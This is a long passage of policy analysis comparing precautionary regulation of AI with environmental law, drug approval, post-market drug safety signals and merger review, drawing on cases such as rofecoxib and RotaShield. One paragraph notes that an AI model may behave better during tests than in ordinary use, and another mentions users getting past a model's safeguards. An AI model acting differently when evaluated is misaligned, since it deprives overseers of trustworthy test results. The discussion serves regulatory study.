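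In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants. It also held that scientific uncertainty could excuse EPA from deciding whether they were dangerous only if it was too profound for a reasoned judgment. In 2009 EPA found that they did endanger health and welfare. Industry groups objected that EPA had not quantified the danger, but in 2012 the D.C. Circuit, citing *Ethyl*, ruled that the agency did not have to. An AI regulator with the same statutory wording would not need to settle whether the probability of disaster was 0.02 per cent or 5 per cent, but it would need to explain why the evidence pointed to a danger.

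EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for motor vehicles on 12 February 2026, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The agency relied mainly on a narrower reading of its legal powers. The repeal took effect in April, and the law firm Davis Polk expects the litigation to reach the Supreme Court. In mid-August the D.C. Circuit had still not set a timetable for arguments on the substance, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog opposed to climate regulation.

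Environmental groups and 24 state attorneys general have asked EPA to reconsider the repeal. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, they say the agency relied on technical analyses done after the public comment period had closed. Wilkey made much the same complaint about the lead rule, so requiring an agency to show the public its evidence can protect either side. The repeal also exposes a weakness in laws that leave the decision to an official's judgment. They let a cautious administration act early, but they also let the next one undo that action.

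### Provisional measures and purely hypothetical risks

The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement covers trade restrictions that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as contaminated food and imported pests. A government normally has to base such a restriction on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception where the scientific evidence is insufficient, but requires the government to seek more information.

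In a 1999 dispute over Japan's rules on imported fruit, the organisation's Appellate Body set out four conditions for the exception, all of which must hold. The evidence must be insufficient, and the government must base its measure on the relevant information available, seek the information it needs for a more objective assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable time. Japan had required exporters to test their pest treatment separately on each variety of a fruit. It lost because it had neither looked for the right evidence nor reviewed the requirement in the roughly four years since the agreement took effect.

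In a later case about apples, the Appellate Body distinguished insufficient evidence from uncertainty. Scientists had studied fire blight, a plant disease, for a long time, so Japan could not invoke the exception merely because some doubt remained. Evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, which would describe the inconclusive tests on the AI model well. The main weakness of Article 5.7 is that it sets no fixed deadline, only "a reasonable period of time", so a government can keep a provisional measure for years before anyone obtains a ruling against it.

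The European Union applies precaution more widely. In a February 2000 Communication, the European Commission said precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, should not discriminate, and should be consistent with measures already taken in similar cases. It also said officials should examine the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, review the measure as new data appear, and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Commission left politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable.

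*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) concerned how little evidence could justify a precautionary ban. Farmers fed animals virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic, to make them grow faster. The EU banned this use in 1998 because it feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, which could make a related human medicine useless. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer pointed out that nobody had proved resistance spread from animals to people in this way.

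The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that authorities may act without conclusive proof of a risk if the available data adequately support it, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on scientifically unverified conjecture. Before acting, they must obtain a scientific assessment from independent experts, though they may depart from the experts' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court also rejected zero risk as a standard, since nobody can prove that a product will never do harm.

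Under both *Pfizer* and *Ethyl*, regulators can act on a suspected mechanism with incomplete support, but not on a guess. On its own, a general argument that advanced AI might one day escape human control would probably not meet the *Pfizer* standard. A test in which a particular model gave a novice usable help with most of the steps towards a weapon would have a much better chance of meeting it, even if nobody knew whether the novice could complete the rest.

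### Making the manufacturer prove safety

Under all these laws, the authority still has to make a case, whereas premarket approval puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. An American company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its trials and approved it, so if the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market.

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist who has long studied the FDA, defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a regulator's veto. Carpenter argues that each part strengthens the other. Drug companies run more experiments than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. They also have reason to behave well, since most of their future profit depends on drugs that the regulator has yet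 to approve.

The FDA approves cancer drugs with severe side effects if the benefits to patients are large enough. But the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, forbids the agency to treat any food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The agency may not consider the dose, the size of the risk or the benefits of the additive.

A matching clause for colourings applies even when the risk is trivial. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve a dye called Orange No. 17, having estimated the lifetime risk of cancer from it at one in 19 billion. The Supreme Court's plurality in the benzene case had given a higher risk, one in a billion, as an example of one that was clearly not significant. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the dye's risk was trivial but held that the clause allowed no exception for trivial risks. In January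 2025 the FDA relied on the clause to withdraw its approval of Red No. 3 in food because high doses cause tumours in male rats, though it stated that the mechanism does not occur in humans.

The clause is hard to evade because a company cannot delay a ban by disputing estimates of the risk at low doses. But in 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found that the clause could block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that they would cause no harm.

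### Does precaution forbid everything?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalizes problems like that of the pesticides into an objection to a strong precautionary principle. This principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates possible risks too. If a government bans nuclear power, people may burn more coal, and if it delays a drug, patients may die for lack of it. The principle therefore forbids regulating, doing nothing and everything in between. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks more than others. They fear new dangers more than familiar ones, and mind losing what they have more than missing a gain.

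Opponents of the lead rule warned that refiners would replace lead with aromatic compounds, some of which cause cancer. Congress had foreseen such substitutions and required EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that the likely replacement would not produce equally or more dangerous emissions. This safeguard proved too narrow because it covered only emissions. MTBE, a replacement that also helped cities reduce smog, leaked from storage tanks and polluted groundwater. McGarity, a law professor, calls the removal of lead a striking success of environmental regulation but faults EPA for allowing the damage from MTBE when it had the powers to prevent it. Sunstein is right that precautions carry risks, but this example suggests that a law can require officials to look for them.

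Some philosophers have tried to rescue the principle by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner argues that decision-makers should choose the option that avoids the worst possible outcome only when four conditions hold: they lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options have outcomes they cannot accept, and the threats are realistic. Without the last condition, anyone could force action by describing a catastrophe.

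Gardiner's conditions would probably support delaying the AI model's release by a month for more tests, because nobody would lose much by waiting. They would give less support to a permanent ban, because people would care a good deal about the gains they gave up if the model could greatly speed up medical research. If both releasing and banning the model could lead to mass deaths, for instance because it would also help to stop a natural pandemic, nobody could choose between them by trying to avoid the worst outcome.

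Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), relies on proportionality, which for him has two parts. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the rule used to justify it must not also rule it out, and the authority should choose the least costly of the consistent precautions. For example, a rule to restrict anything that could plausibly cause mass deaths would support stopping the model. The authority must then ask whether stopping the model could itself plausibly cause mass deaths. If stopping it would only cost money, the rule clearly favors stopping it. If someone can describe a plausible way in which stopping it would kill people, Steel would have the authority try a version of the rule that requires better evidence, and see whether that version still rules out one option and not the other.

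Gardiner and Steel both rebut the charge that precaution always forbids every option. Sunstein himself accepts a limited principle for catastrophes, which puts him close to Gardiner. But Gardiner has to say when a threat is "realistic", and Steel has to say how much evidence makes a mechanism plausible. A company and a regulator who disagree about the tests on a model will also disagree about whether a threat is realistic or a mechanism plausible. Gardiner and Steel show that precaution can be coherent, but they leave the evidentiary threshold to a legislature or court, much as the court set one in *Pfizer* when it required a scientific assessment.

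### An FDA for AI

Several people have proposed premarket approval for AI. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared the most capable general-purpose models with drugs and medical devices and found much in the FDA's approach that governments could adopt. Developers would have to prove that their models were safe enough to pass approval gates, and regulators could examine the evidence directly. Evaluation would continue after release, and industry fees would help pay for it.

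Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful. They list what allows the system to work for drugs. Regulators can define the product and identify the companies developing it. They have tests that measure its risks, and can see whether companies have run them. They can usually detect unauthorized development or sales. It helps that the number of companies is manageable, and that doctors and insurers help enforce the rules.

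An AI model is harder to define than a drug. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can retrain a model on new data or connect it to other software, and either step may change what the model can do. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. A model may also be dangerous before it is sold, because a thief could copy an unapproved model and use it, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before a developer starts a large training run.

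Testing is the more serious obstacle. Drug regulators know from experience to look for harms such as liver damage, and trials often include enough patients to estimate how common they are. AI regulators may be unable to estimate the probability of a harm they can name, and may not think of others. In red-teaming, a common method, testers try to make a model do something harmful, but they can test only the scenarios they think of. The stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis had the same limitation, and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell add that a model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

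Whether tests can prove a model safe matters more for approval than for the other forms of precaution. If the developer must prove safety and no available test can do so, the regulator can either refuse every model or approve models on weak evidence. Refusing them all would amount to a ban that the legislature never voted for. Carpenter and Ezell warn against such a simple decision rule because testers can always imagine a horrific outcome. The legislature would need to state in the approval law what evidence is good enough, such as passing a set of tests, and accept that some dangerous models might pass.

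Conditions for enforcement are better, at least for the largest models, because few companies can afford to develop one and training takes so much computing power that data centre owners might notice an unreported attempt. Even so, a regulator would need many staff and would still miss things. The United States employs more than 60,000 bank examiners. The FDA can require further studies after it approves a drug, but companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008 five years later.

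Carpenter and Ezell present these as problems that policy might solve. Carpenter suggests that governments try parts of the system and learn from the results before committing to an entire agency. He thinks regulation may be easier to reverse in AI than in other fields, which is the opposite of what prof serious fears. The FDA's powers also grew in stages, though disasters prompted the largest expansions. In 1938, after a medicine made with a toxic solvent had killed about a hundred people, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. It strengthened the law in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States.

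## The case for acting in steps: how drug regulators use safety signals

The FDA approves drugs knowing that the trials have probably missed some of the drugs' harms. It keeps monitoring drugs after approval, and if a problem appears, it can order a study, add a warning, restrict who may take the drug or remove it from sale. The milder responses need less evidence.

The process starts with a signal, which is information suggesting that a drug may cause harm. A signal justifies investigation but does not prove that the drug is the cause. Most signals would fall far short of establishing a significant risk, as OSHA had to do for benzene.

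### What approval trials miss

Most trials are too small to reveal a rare harm. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial sees no case at all among n patients taking the drug is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

With 5,000 patients, that chance is 61 per cent, and it falls to 5 per cent only at about 30,000. Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate in 2004 that rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, had been approved with safety data covering about 5,000 patients on the drug.

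Even one case in a trial would be weak evidence that a drug caused the illness, because people also fall ill for other reasons. In the main trial of Janssen's Covid-19 vaccine, one of the 21,895 people who received the vaccine and none of the 21,888 who received a placebo developed a clot in a vein of the brain along with a low platelet count. According to *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022), the trial could not show whether the vaccine was responsible. Later evidence showed that the vaccine does cause this condition, in about four people per million doses. A trial would have needed nearly 800,000 vaccinated people for a 95 per cent chance of at least one case.

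Trials are also short. Researchers had followed the Janssen participants for a median of eight weeks when the FDA authorised the vaccine. In the trial that led to rofecoxib's withdrawal, the drug showed a higher risk than placebo only after eighteen months.

### Finding a signal without counting the users

After approving a drug, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers submit when they suspect that the drug has caused harm. The databases of these reports do not record the people who took the drug and stayed well, so regulators cannot use them to calculate what proportion of users were harmed.

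Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, got around this problem by comparing reports with other reports. Their method takes the share of a drug's reports that name a particular event and divides it by the same share for other drugs. The result is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports naming the event | Other reports | All reports |
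|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 59,700 | 60,000 |

PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = (12/400) ÷ (300/60,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

The event makes up six times as large a share of this drug's reports as of everyone else's. To see whether chance could explain the gap, an analyst calculates chi-squared, which measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. Across the whole database, 312 of 60,400 reports name the event, so 400 reports on an ordinary drug should include about 2. This drug has 12. With N as the total number of reports, the formula is

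χ² = N(ad − bc)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] ≈ 48

A common correction for small counts brings it down to about 44.

Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if the PRR was at least 2, chi-squared was at least 4 and there were at least 3 cases. Chi-squared would reach 4 by chance in slightly under 5 per cent of unrelated drug-event pairs. The invented drug passes easily. Evans and colleagues applied the rule to British reports on 15 new drugs from 1996 to 1998 and found 481 signals. Of these, 70 per cent were already known reactions and 13 per cent probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The remaining 17 per cent, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The high share of known reactions suggests that the rule picks up real effects, but it doesn't show how many the rule misses.

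A PRR of 6 does not mean the drug makes the event six times as likely. People will report heart attacks among users of a heart drug because those users already have heart disease. The ratio also depends on what else people report about the drug. If doctors sent in another 400 reports of a harmless rash, the PRR in the example would fall from 6 to 3, even though the drug was just as dangerous. EMA, the European medicines regulator, accurately calls such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting".

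Analysts also use two other statistical techniques. The first, Bayesian shrinkage, deals with small counts. Three reports when 0.3 are expected give a ratio of 10, but a single misdiagnosis could change that ratio a great deal. Shrinkage pulls such ratios towards 1. A common version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count, so 3 against 0.3 becomes 3.5 against 0.8, a ratio of 4.4. With 300 reports against 30, the same adjustment only lowers the ratio from 10 to 9.9.

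Sequential testing is designed for data that are analysed repeatedly as they accumulate. An analyst who tests a growing set of reports twenty times, accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 25 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential methods make each test stricter so that the overall chance stays at 5 per cent, which lets officials check a new vaccine every week. The 2001 rule is still used alongside other methods. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which screens Japanese reports on antibiotics, applies the rule with a correction for the number of pairs tested and checks the results with a Bayesian measure.

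### Matching the response to the evidence

The cost-loss rule explains why a regulator might want several responses. A response that costs C and prevents a fraction f of a loss L is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above C/(f × L), so each response has its own threshold. Suppose the loss is 100. A warning that costs 0.1 and prevents a fifth of the loss is worthwhile above 0.5 per cent, while a suspension that costs 20 and prevents all of it is worthwhile only above 20 per cent. An agency that puts the probability at 3 per cent should issue the warning, leave the drug on sale and look for evidence that would change its estimate.

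American law roughly follows this pattern. The FDA can start investigating a signal itself without a legal finding, but it needs one for most later steps.

| Response | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Order the manufacturer to do a study | New safety information about a possible serious risk that routine monitoring could not settle |
| List the event as an adverse reaction | "Some basis" for believing that the drug caused it |
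| Add a warning | "Reasonable evidence" of a causal association |
| Advise against any use in certain patients (a contraindication) | For those patients, the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit |
| Restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply the drug | The drug's benefits would not outweigh its risks without the restriction |
| Suspend approval immediately | An "imminent hazard to the public health" |
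| Withdraw approval | New evidence that the drug is unsafe, or no longer shown to be safe, with a chance for the manufacturer to have a hearing |

FDA (2008) distinguishes the "some basis" test for listed reactions from the stricter "reasonable evidence" test for warnings. Even for a warning, FDA's *Guidance for Industry* specifies that a causal relationship "need not have been established". For a contraindication, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires a known hazard, not a theoretical one.

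Officials rarely need the formal powers at the bottom of the table. They can publicly recommend that doctors stop using a product without making a statutory finding, and a manufacturer that expects to lose its market will often stop selling the product. Authorities paused two vaccines this way, in 1999 and 2021, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib without being ordered to.

### RotaShield

RotaShield was a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998, and officials recommended it for all American babies. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment folds into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the label mentioned the condition, and officials asked for monitoring and checked the reports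 early.

By 7 July 1999, 15 cases of intussusception had been reported in infants given rotavirus vaccine, a number that did not look unusual. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compares the reports with the number expected by coincidence. Before the vaccine existed, about 51 infants per 100,000 were hospitalised with the condition each year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so at that rate 14 to 16 infants would have fallen ill within a week of a dose by coincidence. Only 12 of the 15 reports described symptoms that soon, fewer than coincidence would predict.

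The CDC was worried for other reasons. It knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably higher. Thirteen of the infants had fallen ill after their first dose, and there had been only four such reports for all other vaccines combined in the previous eight years. Early data from a Californian health system put the risk in the week after vaccination at 5.7 times the normal level, but there were so few cases that the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 50 times. Minnesota found a similar rate, and neither result was statistically significant.

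On 16 July the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November. It explained that more data would arrive within months and that the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. Waiting would therefore do very little harm, so under the cost-loss rule weak evidence was enough to justify the postponement.

The evidence soon became strong. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes a study of 429 sick infants and 1,763 healthy ones that found a 37-fold increase in risk three to seven days after the first dose. A study of 463,277 children found a 30-fold increase. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. The pause had come seven months after the first report and a month after the CDC alerted its vaccine advisers.

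In October the advisers withdrew their recommendation and the manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew the vaccine. The withdrawal is harder to defend than the pause. Rotavirus was putting more than 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killing 20 to 40, as CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledged, and in trials the vaccine had prevented almost all the hospitalisations. At a rate of one case per 10,000 infants, vaccinating all four million babies born in a year would have caused about 400 bowel obstructions. Eight of the first 15 affected infants needed surgery, and all recovered. On these figures the vaccine would have prevented far more illness than it caused, although the figures leave out the damage to parents' trust in other vaccines.

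The case for the vaccine was stronger in poor countries. Parashar, Hummelman and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* that rotavirus killed about one child in 293 worldwide before the age of five. If RotaShield had prevented only half of those deaths, it would have saved about 17 children for each bowel obstruction it caused. The CDC's advisers had warned that their decision might not suit countries with more disease, but Wyeth withdrew the vaccine everywhere. Bhan and Green (2011) point out in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* that some commentators thought the risk should have been considered minor compared with the deaths in Africa and Asia.

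The next vaccine, Merck's RotaTeq, reached the American market in 2006. Merck and GSK, which was developing a rival vaccine, each had to run a trial with more than 60,000 infants to check for the same problem, according to *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021). The World Health Organization did not recommend rotavirus vaccines for all countries until 2009. RotaShield might have faced similar delays, so only some of the deaths in those years can be attributed to its withdrawal.

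### The Janssen vaccine

The Janssen pause was based on even fewer cases. By 12 April 2021, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins of the brain along with low platelets, out of more than 6.8 million people who had received the vaccine, or fewer than one in a million. The next day, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) recommended a pause.

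Six cases were enough to prompt the pause because the illness was unusual. Brain clots and low platelets rarely occur together, and European doctors had just seen the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used similar technology. Schuchat and Marks said one reason for the pause was that doctors needed to know quickly that heparin, the standard treatment for clots, might make this kind worse.

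The pause lasted ten days. By 21 April reviewers had confirmed 15 cases, including three deaths, among 7.98 million doses. The CDC's advisers considered estimates, reported in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021), that resuming vaccination for all adults would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from Covid-19 over six months and cause about 26 cases of the clotting syndrome. The estimated benefit was much smaller for women under 50, for whom a million doses would prevent 297 hospitalisations and six deaths and cause seven cases of the syndrome. The advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, and the four dissenters wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

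The FDA tightened its response as the evidence improved. In April 2021 it added a warning that a causal link was "plausible". By December analysts had confirmed 54 cases and eight deaths among 14.1 million doses. The rate was about four times that of the first six cases, partly because analysts now counted clots elsewhere in the body. The FDA revised its warning to state that the evidence supported a causal link, and told doctors not to give another dose to anyone who had had the syndrome. The CDC recommended other vaccines instead. In May 2022 the FDA limited the vaccine to adults who could not get another one or would otherwise go unvaccinated.

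The estimated risk had fallen between December and May, from 3.8 cases per million doses to 3.2. Farizo and colleagues justified the restriction partly by the wide availability of vaccines without this risk, which meant most people would lose little by giving up Janssen's. A regulator can therefore have good reason to change its response when only the alternatives have changed.

The pause also showed that a provisional measure can do lasting damage to a product, even if the measure ends on schedule and the authorities then judge the product safe enough to use. The share of adults willing to take the Janssen vaccine fell from 49 per cent to 19 per cent within days. Many health departments had relied on it for homeless and housebound people because it needed only one dose. The effect on other vaccines is less clear. In one poll, 40 per cent of adults said they had become more likely to get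 vaccinated over the past month, but in another survey about half of unvaccinated people said the pause had made them less likely to accept any brand.

### Rofecoxib

The early warning about rofecoxib came from a large randomised trial, and the response was much slower. Merck's VIGOR trial compared the drug with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck wanted to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, 0.5 per cent of the patients taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those taking naproxen. That is roughly 20 heart attacks against 4.

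Merck gave the FDA the results in June 2000. It argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. Kweder explained that leaving people with painful arthritis untreated would have been intolerable. Naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to account for the whole difference, which seems a large effect for a painkiller. But a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's patients had found no added risk after 14 months.

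The FDA changed rofecoxib's label on 11 April 2002. Senator Grassley, who chaired the hearing on the drug, counted this as a delay of 22 months (Grassley, 2004). The new label described the heart attacks under "Precautions" instead of "Warnings" and recommended against long-term use of the highest dose. In September 2004 a trial in patients at risk of colon polyps found more heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib than with placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug.

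Graham (2004), an FDA drug safety official, estimates in his Senate testimony, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, that rofecoxib caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, suggest as many as 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events worldwide. They applied the last trial's rate of 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients to 80 million users. This figure is probably too high, because many people took the drug only briefly and the paper's own analysis found an increased risk only after three months of continuous use. Both estimates also cover the drug's entire time on the market, so only part of the harm came after the FDA received the trial results.

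Spontaneous reports were little help because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. Medical records are more useful because they also cover people who stayed well. Using British records, Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared each patient's use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's earlier use. This method would have detected the danger within two years of the drug's launch in May 1999. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals were already unusually high by January 2000, and that the excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal. Both studies looked back at a drug already known to be dangerous, whereas an analyst in 2000 would have had to pick it out from many other drugs and chance fluctuations.

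### Why the response to rofecoxib was slower

Graham blamed the delay partly on the standard of proof. He said the FDA considered an approved drug safe until someone showed with 95 per cent certainty that it was not, and he compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella when the forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of rain. The comparison is inexact, because a significance test measures how often chance would produce so large a difference if the drug were harmless, not the probability that the drug is harmful. But his complaint has force, since the test that helps keep useless drugs from being approved also makes it harder to act against dangerous drugs already on the market.

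Kweder defended the agency's caution. Smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and aspirin all affect the risk of a heart attack, and studies of ordinary patients had given conflicting results. She argued that long trials against placebo offered the best chance of a clear answer. One of these trials did settle the question, but millions of people were taking the drug in the meantime.

Waiting for that answer was a reason not to ban rofecoxib in 2000, but a poor reason not to issue a prominent warning, which even then required only reasonable evidence of an association with a serious hazard. A fivefold difference in a randomised trial was much stronger evidence than the CDC had when it paused RotaShield. But the CDC could pause the vaccine with little harm during the rotavirus off-season, while withdrawing rofecoxib would have deprived patients of a drug that caused fewer ulcers. The FDA also had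 to negotiate label changes with manufacturers, because Congress did not let it order them until 2007.

Graham also pointed to a conflict of interest. The same office that had approved rofecoxib decided whether to act against it, and the drug safety office could only try to persuade that office. To act against the drug, officials in the approving office would have had to admit they had missed something.

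The label change also shows how acting in steps can fail. According to Graham, it did not change how often doctors prescribed the highest dose. In the cost-loss calculation, a warning that prevents none of the harm has an f of zero, so no probability is high enough to make it worthwhile. A regulator that counts such a warning as a response may also put off further action. Graham testified that in September 2004 a senior official asked him why he had studied heart attacks at all, since the FDA had already changed the label.

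### Missing reports and publicity

Doctors and patients leave many harms unreported. The CDC estimated that it had received about half of the RotaShield cases, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 per cent of serious drug reactions go unreported. Under-reporting does not distort a PRR if doctors report the same fraction of every reaction for every drug, say one case in ten, because the shares stay the same. But under-reporting still delays detection, because analysts must wait longer for enough cases.

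Publicity distorts the ratio. Suppose a news story leads doctors to report three times as many cases of the event in the earlier example, and nothing else changes. The drug would then have 36 cases among 424 reports, and its PRR would rise from 6 to 17 even though the drug was no more dangerous. After the RotaShield pause, the number of reported cases rose from 15 to 112, all in infants who had fallen ill before mid-August. Reviewers or doctors confirmed 98 of them. The publicity helped officials find missed cases, but it also made later counts impossible to compare with earlier ones.

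### When one case would be too many

All these methods also require some people to be harmed first. For drugs this is often tolerable because each case is a small part of the total possible harm. Reports of illness in fifteen infants led to a pause that protected millions. The rule of Evans and colleagues needs at least three cases, which for most drug reactions is a tiny fraction of the number that would follow if nobody acted.

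Waiting for several incidents before acting is harder to justify when a single one could account for most of the possible loss. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, that first incident could do all the damage, and a regulator that waited for three would act too late to prevent it. Suspending the model would also come too late if the developer had already published its weights.

The absence of disasters would not be very reassuring either. If the chance of a disaster were one in ten each year, there would still be a 35 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Drug regulators can learn faster from an absence of harm because every patient is a separate test. CDC notes that officials could link RotaShield to intussusception because the condition appeared soon after vaccination and affected about one infant in 10,000. It is harder to link a vaccine to harms that are much rarer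 or take years to appear, and a catastrophe from AI could be both rare and slow to develop.

Near misses might provide some of the missing evidence, since they are more common than disasters. For the model in the opening example, a near miss could be a case where a user got past its safeguards and obtained working instructions for a weapon but never built one. Reports of such events would show which safeguards fail and how, and some AI laws now require them for the most serious cases. Unlike a drug regulator, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can also count the model's users, so it could calculate how often a failure occurs.

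A PRR could show that one model produces an unusually large share of a certain kind of near miss. It would not reveal a weakness that all models share, because it compares each model with the others. If every model could help a novice with the same step towards a weapon, each would have a ratio close to 1.

Near misses also can't give the agency in the example the probability it lacks. The expected number of disasters a year is the number of near misses multiplied by the chance that one of them turns into a disaster. Suppose a developer records 50 serious near misses a year. If one in 100 led to an attack, there would be an attack every two years on average, but if one in a million did, there would be one every 20,000 years. Aviation authorities can estimate the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster from past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI and biological weapons.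 The developer may not even know whether the user in a near miss was a terrorist, a student or a safety researcher.

An agency could still use near misses to justify less drastic responses. A verified case in which a model gave a stranger usable instructions would be a good reason to order further tests, require a stronger safeguard or restrict access to one feature while the developer investigated. The agency would need a different kind of evidence to block a release entirely, because there are no reports about a model that nobody has used.

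## The case for acting on forecasts: merger review in young markets

A competition authority normally reviews a merger before it happens, when nobody has yet paid a higher price or lost a better product because of it. If the authority waited for evidence of harm, the companies would by then have combined their staff, systems and customer data, and a court would struggle to separate them. Congress therefore built a forecast into the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, which bars acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". In *Brown Shoe* (1962) the Supreme Court read those words as dealing with probabilities, rather than certainties or "ephemeral possibilities".

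In principle, this wording gives the authorities a lot of freedom, but they have found it much easier to use in old markets, such as banking or cement, where economists have years of price and sales data. A young market may have few customers and no history of price changes, and the product that matters most may not exist yet.

### Market share as a proxy

The Supreme Court made it easier for the government to challenge mergers in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). Two banks planned a merger that would have given them at least 30 per cent of the Philadelphia banking market. The Court held that judges should block a merger that produces a firm with an undue market share and significantly increases concentration, unless the evidence clearly shows that the merger would not harm competition. The government can therefore start by proving the market shares, without showing how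 the merger would raise prices. The companies then have to produce evidence that the shares are misleading.

Authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the HHI is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the HHI rises to 3,400. Under the 2023 guidelines, the American merger authorities presume harm if a merger would raise the HHI by more than 100 and either leave it above 1,800 or give the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) kept the guidelines in force in a memo to staff, *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025), though many lawyers had expected the Trump administration to drop or rewrite them.

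Companies can rebut the presumption by showing that rivals could easily enter the market, or that past sales are a poor guide to the future. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers because one of them had few uncommitted reserves left, so its past sales overstated how strongly it could compete. This arrangement lets an authority act without a precise forecast, and gives the companies, which have the best information, a reason to reveal it. The arrangement depends on a long record of ordinary markets in which concentration and harm often occurred together. There is no comparable record for laws that use training compute as a proxy for an AI model's capability.

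The shortcut fails when a large company buys a start-up. If a firm with share a buys one with share b, the HHI rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

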